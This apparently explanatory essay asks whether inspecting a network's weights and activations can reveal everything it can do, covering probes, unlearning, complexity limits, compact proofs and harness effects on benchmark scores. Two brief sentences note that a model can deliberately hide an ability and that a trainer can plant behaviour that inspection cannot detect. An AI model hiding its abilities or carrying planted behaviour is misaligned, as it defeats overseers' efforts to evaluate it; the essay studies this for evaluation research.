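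This is a demanding test because random sampling works so well. If a network's true accuracy is p and someone tries it on n random inputs, the typical error of the estimate is:

√(p·(1 − p)/n)

If a model's accuracy is 95 per cent, estimating it by running the model on 100 inputs gives a typical error of about 2.2 percentage points, and 10,000 inputs reduce that to about 0.2. An explanation that takes as much computation as 10,000 runs therefore has to come within about 0.2 points to be as accurate as sampling. A predictor like the one from Unterthiner and colleagues takes little computation to use, but extra computation doesn't reduce its error, while running the model on more inputs keeps reducing the sampling error.

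Understanding how a network works could help most with rare events, which sampling easily misses. If a network does something dangerous on one input in a million, estimating that rate to within about 10% would take around 100 million runs. Someone who understood the mechanism might calculate the rate directly.

So far, the results come from tiny networks. In January 2026 the centre released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that do simple tasks. Some read a list of numbers, one at a time, and report the position of the second largest. The largest network that the centre's researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. It has 4 hidden units and reads lists of three numbers. They had put a lot of work into one with 432 parameters, which has 16 hidden units and reads lists of ten, but had not fully understood it.

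A rough count suggests why the step from 32 to 432 is so large. The units in these networks use relu, so each unit is either on or off at each number in the list. The smaller network has 4 × 3 = 12 of these on/off states, which allows at most 4,096 patterns, few enough to check one by one. The larger one has 16 × 10 = 160, which allows more than 10⁴⁸ patterns. Many of those can't occur, but explaining the network still requires some method other than listing the ones that do.

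Nanda and colleagues explained a much bigger network that does modular addition, but its task had a clean mathematical structure that suited a known tool. The centre's standard is also stricter than many purposes require, since an inspector could learn something useful about a network without being able to predict its accuracy to a fraction of a point. But a laptop can test whether the 432-parameter network can find the second-largest number by running it on 10,000 random lists, which takes almost no time.

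## Whether internal evidence reveals abilities that tests miss

If a model's activations contain the right answer to a question but the model gives a wrong one, a test that scores only answers underestimates what the model knows. Researchers usually look for such gaps with probes, which are trained on labelled examples. The test used for comparison is often a single plain prompt, so a probe can score higher just because more work went into it.

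### Facts that a model fails to state

In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues measured how much more knowledge three open models contain than their answers show. The models were versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers gave them about 1,700 questions whose answers are hard to guess, such as who wrote a certain book. Each model answered each question 1,000 times.

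Whether any one answer is right depends partly on luck, so the researchers define knowledge by ranking. For each question, they take every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect answer, and some method of scoring answers:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

The external scores use only the model's output probabilities. One is the probability that the model produces the answer. Another is the probability that it labels the answer correct when asked to judge it. The internal score comes from a probe trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations.

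One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Here are Gemma's scores for two correct and four incorrect answers, which make eight pairs:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of labelling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
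| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranked the answers perfectly, although it gave even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50 per cent chance of being right. Across all the questions, K was on average 40 per cent higher with the probe than with the best external score. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. In about 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

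In those cases the researchers had to add the true answer to the list themselves, so the probe could show that a model encoded a fact only if someone already knew that fact. When they used the probe to choose among the answers the models had produced, average accuracy rose only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. It would have reached 32.0 per cent if the true answer had always been on the list.

The comparison also favoured the probe. It was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores involved no training. The models were also prompted to return only the answer, which left no room for reasoning. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) has a similar imbalance. Its probes picked the right option more often than Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B did, but the probes had been trained on the correct answers to other questions.

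In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small Qwen model (0.6 billion parameters) whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half did. The model answered "yes" every time, so it scored 50 per cent, but a probe on its activations reached an AUC of 0.96. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen valid conclusion higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

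Most of that information was also in the model's output. Before it picks a word, the model gives "yes" and "no" a score each, and the difference between the two had an AUC of 0.89 without any training. The model always preferred "yes", but less strongly when the conclusion was invalid. The researchers could therefore correct it with a single number, τ:

answer "yes" only if (score for "yes" − score for "no") > τ

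The model's ordinary answers correspond to τ = 0. Raising τ to about 2.9 increased accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent, and putting four worked examples in the prompt did equally well. Letting the model reason before answering raised accuracy to 90.2 per cent, compared with 89.8 for the probe, so a tester who did this would have found everything the probe found without looking inside the model. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's lead over the output scores shrank to 0.008.

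This doesn't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, though, because Gekhman and colleagues compared rankings, and adding the same number to every score leaves a ranking unchanged. Their models also recalled facts, while Villuri's checked logic.

A more likely explanation is that recall depends heavily on how someone asks. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia without looking inside the models. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts by this standard, yet couldn't recall 25 to 33 per cent of them from ordinary questions unless they could think first. Across the models, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly.

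Some of that gap follows from the definitions. A model passes the storage test if it succeeds at either of two tasks, but it must get all four ordinary questions right to count as knowing the fact. If it had an independent 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each task and question, it would pass the storage test 99 per cent of the time and get all four questions right 66 per cent of the time. The effect of thinking is harder to dismiss, because the questions are the same whether or not the model thinks first.

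In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found the same effect with repeated attempts, using models whose reasoning mode they could switch on and off. One of their question sets covered the same kinds of fact as *Inside-Out*. With reasoning on, the models found answers that they had missed in 100 attempts with it off. On one set of hard questions, Qwen3-32B nearly doubled the share it got right at least once.

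Part of the benefit seems to come from the extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the repeated sentence "Let me think.", its accuracy on those hard questions still rose from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent. Recalling related facts helped more, unless the model made them up.

The two studies led by Gekhman used different models, so it isn't clear how many of the answers that models never produced in *Inside-Out* would have appeared with reasoning. But *Inside-Out* shows that a probe beats a short-answer test, which is no longer the best behavioural test available.

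### Forecasting success from the question alone

A probe can also read a model's activations after it has processed a question but before it has written anything, and predict whether it will get the answer right. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, did this in a very simple way. They averaged the activations for questions that a model went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference w between the two averages. A new question with activations h gets the score

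(h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the averages. A high score means that the activations look like those for questions the model gets right.

The researchers found this direction using general-knowledge quiz questions, for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and then tried it on other subjects. They compared it with a predictor that saw only the text of the question and had learned from the same quiz results, and with asking the model how confident it was. These are the AUCs, averaged over the six models:

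| Questions | Probe | Text of the question | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge quiz | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| School maths word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On the quiz itself, the text-only predictor did better than the probe for five of the six models. The probe did better when the subject changed, which is useful because testers don't yet have graded answers for a new subject. Asking a model how confident it is can also work well, at least with a larger model. Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.91 on simple sums, compared with 0.84 for the probe.

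None of the three methods could predict success on the word problems. The probe worked on sums like 5 plus 2, so the presence of numbers alone doesn't explain the failure. Either the activations contain no sign of success on longer problems, or they contain one in a different direction from the one for trivia.

A model's internal activations do seem to contain information about whether it will solve a maths problem. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes directly on maths problems. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B at its lowest reasoning effort, the probe's AUC was 0.78, against 0.68 for a predictor based on the words in the question. At the highest effort, the model solved more problems (92.0 per cent instead of 86.6), but the probe's AUC fell to 0.64. A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at that effort, but it did much worse than the simple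 one at predicting how often the model would succeed.

One would expect this kind of drop if the model works out most of its answer while reasoning, after the probe's measurement. If so, such probes would be less useful for the strongest models, because they rely on long reasoning.

Results on code look better when the baseline is as weak as prompt length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.88 for predicting from hidden states whether a model's first attempt at a programming task will pass its tests, compared with 0.66 from prompt length. Lugoloobi and colleagues found a smaller gap for one small coding model when the baseline used the words of the task, with 0.91 from a probe and 0.86 from the words alone.

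A question's words predict success so well because some questions are hard for nearly every model. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a probe learns about the particular model by predicting one model's success from another's activations, using versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma of similar size. The other model's activations generally worked about as well as the model's own. Any two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of maths problems, so a sign that one will fail is usually a sign that the other will too.

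The researchers then looked only at questions on which the models differed. For facts, a model's own activations were the better guide, but they closed only about 5 per cent of the gap between the best alternative and a perfect score. For maths, they had no advantage. This makes sense if each model has memorised somewhat different facts, while a hard maths problem is hard for all of them. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) likewise found that a predictor trained on many models' past answers worked just as well for other models as for the one it was built from.

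Differences in task difficulty can make a failure predictor look much better than it is. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give the example of an AI agent that attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores what the agent does and gives every attempt at the same task the same failure risk, with a higher risk for the second task. The 10 successes and 10 failures form 100 success-failure pairs. The predictor ranks 81 pairs correctly and 1 incorrectly, and ties on the 18 pairs that come from the same task. Counting each tie as half, its AUC is 0.90.

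Published systems for predicting agents' failures often score between 0.85 and 0.94. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only attempts by the same model at the same task, early predictions, including those from probes, fell to between 0.50 and 0.55. This matters less to a tester who wants to know which tasks a model can do than to an engineer who wants to stop a failing run. But the tester still needs to know whether activations improve predictions beyond what a description of the task allows, because earlier work that the researchers cite reached 0.84 using features of the task alone.

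*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) comes closest to comparing internal evidence with a model's output on equal terms. It uses a probe to predict when a language model's answers to physics problems are sensitive to misleading shortcuts, and compares the probe with a measure of uncertainty in the model's output. Both were fitted to labelled data. The probe scored 0.76 and the output measure 0.73, but with only 135 families of problems, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The probe does have the advantage of making its prediction before the model writes anything.

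Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes' forecasts to send easy maths problems to cheaper models, which cut costs by up to 70 per cent without losing accuracy. But these probes are trained on test results and predict further test results. If the tests fail to bring out an ability, the probe learns to predict failure. When a probe gives a high score to a question the model then gets wrong, the model might have an ability the test missed, or the score might be one of the probe's many errors, and only a better test can settle which.

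### What remains after unlearning

Developers sometimes train a finished model further to remove private or dangerous knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. A test can show that the model no longer states the information, but can't easily show that the information is gone. Internal evidence is easier to use here than usual, because one clear trace of the information refutes the claim that nothing is left.

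Some evidence suggests that models often retain knowledge they no longer state. Gekhman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models that could no longer recall a fact after further training still carried information about it in their activations. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) taught facts about invented people to models that handle both text and images, then made the models unlearn some of those people. The more people the models had to unlearn, the less they stated about them, but a measure of remaining knowledge called Exposure rose. The paper interprets this as a sign that heavy unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it.

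In the same paper, the researchers checked the model's internals before unlearning started. They traced which parts of the model influenced its answers, to confirm that it had learned about the invented people. This check is useful because a model that never learned a fact will pass any test of having forgotten it.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compared 12 unlearning methods on four language models. It measured how sensitive each model's performance was to small changes in its weights, before and after unlearning. Methods that looked alike in tests of forgetting often changed the models in very different ways and did different amounts of damage to related knowledge that the models should have kept. So a test score is a poor guide to what unlearning did to the weights. But these measures describe the weights as a whole, so they can't show whether a particular fact survives.

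Better behavioural tests would catch some of what ordinary ones miss. According to *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), how much an unlearned model seems to have forgotten can depend on whether testers let it write freely or compare the probabilities it gives to set answers. The paper also warns that some tests supply new information, so a model that seems to remember a fact may have learned it during the test.

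Probes can go wrong in the same way. If a probe's training examples include the facts that the model is supposed to have lost, the probe can learn those facts itself. Researchers could control for this by training the same probe on a model that never saw the material, much as they compare trained networks with random ones. Even if the probe finds a real trace of the facts, the model may no longer be able to use it.

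Knowledge that survives unlearning is hidden by accident, but a model can also hide an ability deliberately. In experiments, methods that examine a model's internals have sometimes detected deliberate hiding, but not reliably enough to rule it out.

### Forecasting abilities by fine-tuning

Instead of using labelled examples to train a probe, a tester could use them to fine-tune the model itself. If the model then does the task, the tester has seen the ability and doesn't have to infer it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning to forecast abilities that a series of models did not have yet.

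On some tasks, small models do no better than guessing, and performance starts to rise only when models become good enough at predicting text. If L is a model's loss on ordinary text (lower is better), the pattern is roughly:

accuracy = B + A·max(E − L, 0)

Accuracy stays at the guessing level B until the loss falls below a threshold E, and then climbs at a rate set by A. Fine-tuning on the task raises E, so weaker models start to succeed, and more examples raise it further. Snell and colleagues fitted a curve to this effect, where D is the number of examples:

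E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

The researchers then extended the curve down to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt, to estimate how good a model has to be before it can do the task without fine-tuning.

The researchers fitted the curve using versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four standard benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. They could predict the change from models trained with about a quarter of the necessary computing power for exam questions and maths word problems, and about half for grammar and common sense.

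The larger models already existed, so this forecast was made in hindsight. Snell and colleagues also made one in advance. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 per cent of a set of hard programming problems. They predicted that a larger version trained in the same way would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no such model to test the prediction.

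A forecast that reaches only two to four times further in computing power gives little warning. For abilities that models already show to some degree, Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI has forecast performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. They also can't tell whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that the small model already has or teaches it a new one. If it brings out an existing ability, the forecast partly reveals what the small model can already do.

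Probes need much less computation. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues computed theirs in under three minutes on an ordinary processor, and about 160 graded questions were enough for decent results. But that is a weak argument for probes when the question is whether a model has a dangerous ability. *Inside-Out* could have fine-tuned its models to recall facts, using the same 2,000 questions that trained the probe, and then tested them on the rest. Without that comparison, it's hard to say that the probe found anything that an equally thorough test of the models' answers would have missed.

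### Looking for an ability that nobody has named

Fine-tuning and probes both require someone to choose an ability and collect examples of it, which nobody can do for an ability they haven't thought of. Gekhman and colleagues needed the correct answers to their questions. Snell and colleagues got their most informative results from a few hundred training examples per task. The probes that forecast success needed hundreds or thousands of graded attempts, and a search for traces after unlearning needs a list of what the developers tried to remove.

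A probe could get round this if it worked well beyond the examples it learned from. The trivia probe also worked for cities and birth years, but it failed on word problems, and a tester could not have predicted from its performance on trivia where it would stop working. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained separate probes on their smaller sets of questions, most of the resulting directions were almost unrelated. The activations apparently don't contain a general signal that the model can do a task, or at least not one that such a simple method can find.

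Even when researchers know which ability to look for, failing to find evidence of it is hard to interpret. Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked their smallest model whether a stated final position was right. For paths of two or three moves, a probe found some information about the correct answer (an AUC of 0.70). For four to six moves, it found almost none (0.58), and the researchers reasonably concluded that the model hadn't worked out where the ant was. But the probe used only what the model had computed before it wrote anything. If the model could write down the ant's position after each move, it would have to track only one move at a time, and it might solve the longer paths even though the probe found almost nothing.

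## Whether any inspection can list everything a model can do

Unlike a probe, a complete inspection would list all of a model's abilities, including those nobody had thought of. The best argument that this is possible is that researchers already have all the necessary information.

The weights and architecture determine a score z for every possible next token, and the software that runs the model turns these scores into probabilities with a sampling rule, usually this one:

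probability of token i = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(z_V/T))

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second token given the first, and so on. So anyone who has the weights, the architecture and the sampling rule can calculate the probability of any answer to any prompt. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, but the calculation is otherwise complete.

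The sampling rule can greatly change how often a model gets a long answer right. Suppose that at every step of a 100-token answer, the right token has a score of 2 and the only plausible alternative has a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the right token 88 per cent of the time and gets all 100 right about three times in a million. At a temperature of 0.5, those rates rise to 98.2 per cent and 16 per cent.

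A complete table of inputs and outputs is easy to make for a very small network. The table has four rows for the nine-number network and 12,769 for the modular addition network, and a computer can fill in either one almost at once.

### More prompts than anyone could run

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of exactly 20 tokens. A billion computers each running a billion prompts per second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10³⁵ of them. Kimi K3's larger vocabulary allows about 10¹⁰⁴ such prompts, and the model accepts inputs 50,000 times as long.

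Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones to test. If only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10²⁰ sensible prompts of just 20 tokens, or about a sentence. Running all of them at a billion per second would take about 3,200 years.

Even a finished table would list outputs rather than abilities. Someone would still have to work out which rows contain a correct proof or a working program, and which rows belong to the same ability. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes up 810,000 rows, but most people would call it one ability. A useful list of abilities therefore has to summarize the table.

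A summary can be short even when the number of prompts is huge. A few lines of trigonometry cover all 12,769 rows of the addition table. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights are already a short description of a much larger table, since they determine its output for all 10¹⁰⁴ prompts. To get a list of abilities from the weights, an inspector needs a way to answer general questions, such as whether any prompt gets the model to produce working malware, with far less work than running every prompt.

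### What the theory of computation rules out

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how they are written. It states that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. This seems at first to rule out any method for listing everything a model can do.

The proof starts by assuming that a procedure could determine whether any given program adds two numbers correctly. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P until it stops and then adds the two numbers. The new program adds correctly if and only if P eventually stops. The procedure could then determine whether any given program stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

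This argument depends on programs that might run forever. A forward pass always ends after a fixed number of steps, and limiting the length of inputs and outputs leaves a finite number of cases, so running them all would be a correct procedure. The theorem could still apply to a model that can write and run its own programs with unlimited time and memory. But any ability that matters in practice has to work within limited time and memory, which makes the number of cases finite again.

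So complete inspection isn't impossible in Rice's sense, but it may take far too long. A small network built from a logic puzzle shows why. The puzzle has a row of switches, each either on (1) or off (0), and a list of conditions such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is on, or switch 3 is off". One unit is enough to check that condition:

c = 1 − relu(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

This gives 0 when switch 3 is on and the other two are off, and 1 in every other case. With m conditions, the network's output is:

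y = relu(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ − (m − 1))

The output is 1 if every condition holds and 0 otherwise. All the weights are small whole numbers, and every unit's label is exactly right. An auditor of the kind Cammarata used would give this network a perfect score. But finding out whether it can ever output 1 requires solving the puzzle, and 50 switches have about 10¹⁵ possible settings.

Puzzles of this kind are NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking whether a relu network has a given property is NP-complete too. As with passing and failing a test, one answer is easier to prove than the other. A single setting of the switches proves that the network can output 1, but a proof that it never does may have to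 be extremely long.

Searching for circuits can be just as hard. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, examined many versions of the task for simple layered networks. Many were intractable, some even when an approximate answer would do. The researchers also found more modest questions about circuits that a computer can answer efficiently.

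### Why trained networks may be easier

These worst-case hardness results show that no known method is fast for every network, but a particular trained network may be much easier to inspect than the hardest one of its size.

The solver that Katz and colleagues presented in the same paper is an example. Once every relu unit is fixed as on or off, the rest is ordinary linear algebra, but there are usually far too many on/off patterns to try them all. The solver instead lets a unit's input and output break the relu rule at first, then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases, on and off, only when it has to. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which describes a similar tool for image networks, notes that in many cases no splitting is needed, which makes the method efficient in practice.

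Katz and colleagues tested their solver on networks for a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. It could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could, but the ACAS Xu networks are still tiny compared with a language model. They also have only a few inputs, each with a clear physical meaning, so an engineer can write down exactly what the network must never do. Nobody has a formula for "gives useful help with a chemical weapon". A solver also checks only the properties that somebody has written down, so it would not produce a list of abilities however fast it ran.

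It's an open question how much of a language model's behaviour is as hard to inspect as the worst case. Training tends to produce structure that works on many inputs, as it did in the addition network, which should make inspection easier. An ability that depends on one very unusual prompt is more like the logic puzzle. If finding the prompt would take more computing power than anyone has, nobody can trigger the ability by accident or by searching for the prompt, so leaving it off the list may do no harm. The exception is an ability that somebody planted. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a network can give it behaviour that no efficient inspection will detect.

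### Proofs that cover every input

A few researchers have tried to prove statements about everything a network does without running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked with 151 small transformers that each read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and report the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. They chose four numbers because it was the longest input they could still test exhaustively. On average, the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time.

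The researchers first worked out how the networks do it. Each has a single attention head, which gives more attention to larger numbers and then copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. For the input 10, 20, 30, 31, the head therefore gives 31 about 77 per cent of its attention and 30 nearly all the rest, and the network outputs 31.

They then used this explanation to write programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy from its weights. A program is valid only if its guarantee is correct for any weights, so the worst a wrong explanation can do is make the guaranteed minimum much lower than the network's real accuracy. The record of the program's calculation on a particular network is a proof of the guarantee, and its length depends on how many operations the program needs.

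| Method | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use much more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The method in the second row takes about four million times less work than running every input. It works because the attention head produces a weighted average. For example, in the input 5, 9, 30, 12, the right answer is 30. The 5 and the 9 might each pull the network towards a wrong answer, but together they can't pull it further than the worse of them could alone. The program can therefore check inputs with only 5s or only 9s beside the 30 and the 12. If the network gets all of those right, it must also get the mixture right.

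The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they replace parts of the network with simpler versions and have to allow for the worst possible effect of the difference. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y can be anything from 0 to 63. The total is always 0. But a proof that finds the lowest value of each part separately gets 0 for the first and −63 for the second, so it has to allow for a total of −63. To avoid this, the proof has to use the fact that both parts depend on the same y. Much of the researchers' ingenuity went into using such facts while keeping the proofs short, and one such trick accounts for the difference between the last two rows.

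Even the 95.3 per cent guarantee is a poor estimate of ability. Random sampling, the Alignment Research Center's standard of comparison, would give the accuracy of one of these networks to within a few hundredths of a percentage point after 10,000 runs. Unlike sampling, a proof covers the inputs nobody tried. But a 95.3 per cent guarantee leaves nearly 790,000 inputs on which the network might do anything, and a dangerous ability could easily involve far fewer inputs than that.

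### How errors grow with depth

Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of unexplained errors as a key obstacle to using such proofs on larger networks. Each simplification leaves a small error that looks like noise. In a real network these errors mostly don't add up in the worst possible way, but a proof has to rule out the worst case, and the researchers doubt that there is always a short explanation of why it doesn't occur. When they simplified three of their network's matrices separately, they had to allow for an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

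A simple calculation shows how quickly this gets out of hand. Let ε be the largest error that could have built up by a given layer. If the next layer can stretch an error by a factor of up to K and its own simplification adds up to δ, then:

new ε = K·ε + δ

With K = 2 and δ = 0.01, the error could reach about 10 after ten layers, a thousand times the error from any one layer. After 93 layers, the number in Kimi K3, it could reach about 10²⁶, though the real error might be tiny throughout.

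Later work has extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) covers networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 such rearrangements, so the networks have 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had published different explanations of how these networks work, and Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from either. Their own explanation combined elements of both. With it, they could guarantee at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained, in about a third of the time it takes to run every input.

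The saving is modest, but the proofs exposed gaps in two published explanations that their authors had thought were good. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose because they measure both an explanation's accuracy and its simplicity. Wu and colleagues also mention Yip and colleagues, who bound the error of modular addition networks in linear time, so doubling the size of the problem only doubles the work.

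People had to write each of these proofs by hand, for one kind of network and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how a program could build such a proof. The method starts from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses a single set of features for many layers. The proof would follow the features from layer to layer, with an error at each step similar to the one in the formula above.

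Part of that error arises when several features act on the same neuron, because ReLU makes their joint effect different from the sum of their separate effects. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature supplied about 30 per cent of the total feature strength at a typical neuron. The researchers added a training penalty that raised this share to 80 per cent, while the crosscoder's reconstruction error rose by only a fifth. The proof can then treat most neurons as if they responded to one feature at a time.

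The researchers tested this on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. They got meaningful guarantees for single layers of neurons but not for the whole model, because the errors were still too large. Kimi K3 has about 85,000 times as many parameters. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates that are right in typical cases. This would avoid much of the build-up of errors but lose the certainty that made proofs attractive for ruling out abilities.

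### The same weights in a different setup

Even someone who could answer any question about a model's weights couldn't say what the model can do without knowing what software surrounds it.

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of small puzzle games with no instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one, according to results from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a larger gap for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for an earlier version of Astra.

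| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves its private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. GPT-6 Astra's score in the standard setup depended heavily on how much it was allowed to reason, rising from 38.6 per cent at medium effort to 62.7 per cent at maximum. In the adapted setup, it scored more than 98 per cent at every effort level from medium upwards.

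OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the standard setup of the time lowered the scores of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After each move, the software deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted its oldest parts. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

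The scores also reflect how many moves a model needs compared with people, so part of the gain is in efficiency. But with the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI has an interest in this result. Still, according to The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, accepted that it is fair to use general-purpose settings available to every customer. He said that using different settings for different companies makes scores harder to compare, but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs are reported. Someone who wants to know what a model can do has good reason to prefer the higher score, since any user could turn on the same settings.

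The setup is ordinary software, often short and readable, so an inspector could examine it along with the weights. This works for a model that a company runs in one fixed product. The list of abilities would then apply to that product, and the company would need a new list whenever it changed the memory, the tools or the time limit.

Small changes in setup can have large effects on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time will complete 1,000 steps without a mistake in only 37 per cent of attempts. If a program recognises every mistake and lets the model try that step once more, and the second try is as reliable as the first, the success rate rises to 99.9 per cent. To predict the success rate, an inspector who looked only at the weights would have to know the error rate very precisely and whether such a program exists for the task. Programmers can often write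 one for code, which a computer can run and test, but rarely for a business plan.

The prompt can also supply knowledge that the weights lack. OpenAI mentions a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. The model probably knew the original Slay the Spire, which must have helped, but it had to learn whatever was new while playing. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in its own shorthand and used them to plan its moves. The ability to learn this way is in the weights, and an inspector might find it there. But the games the model can then play, and the laboratory procedures it can follow, depend partly on what people give it.

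Nobody controls how a model is set up once its weights are public. Anyone can download Kimi K3, connect it to new tools, give it manuals written after its training and let it run for as long as they can afford. An inspector in 2026 could describe what the model can do with 2026 software, but would have to guess what people will later build around the same weights.
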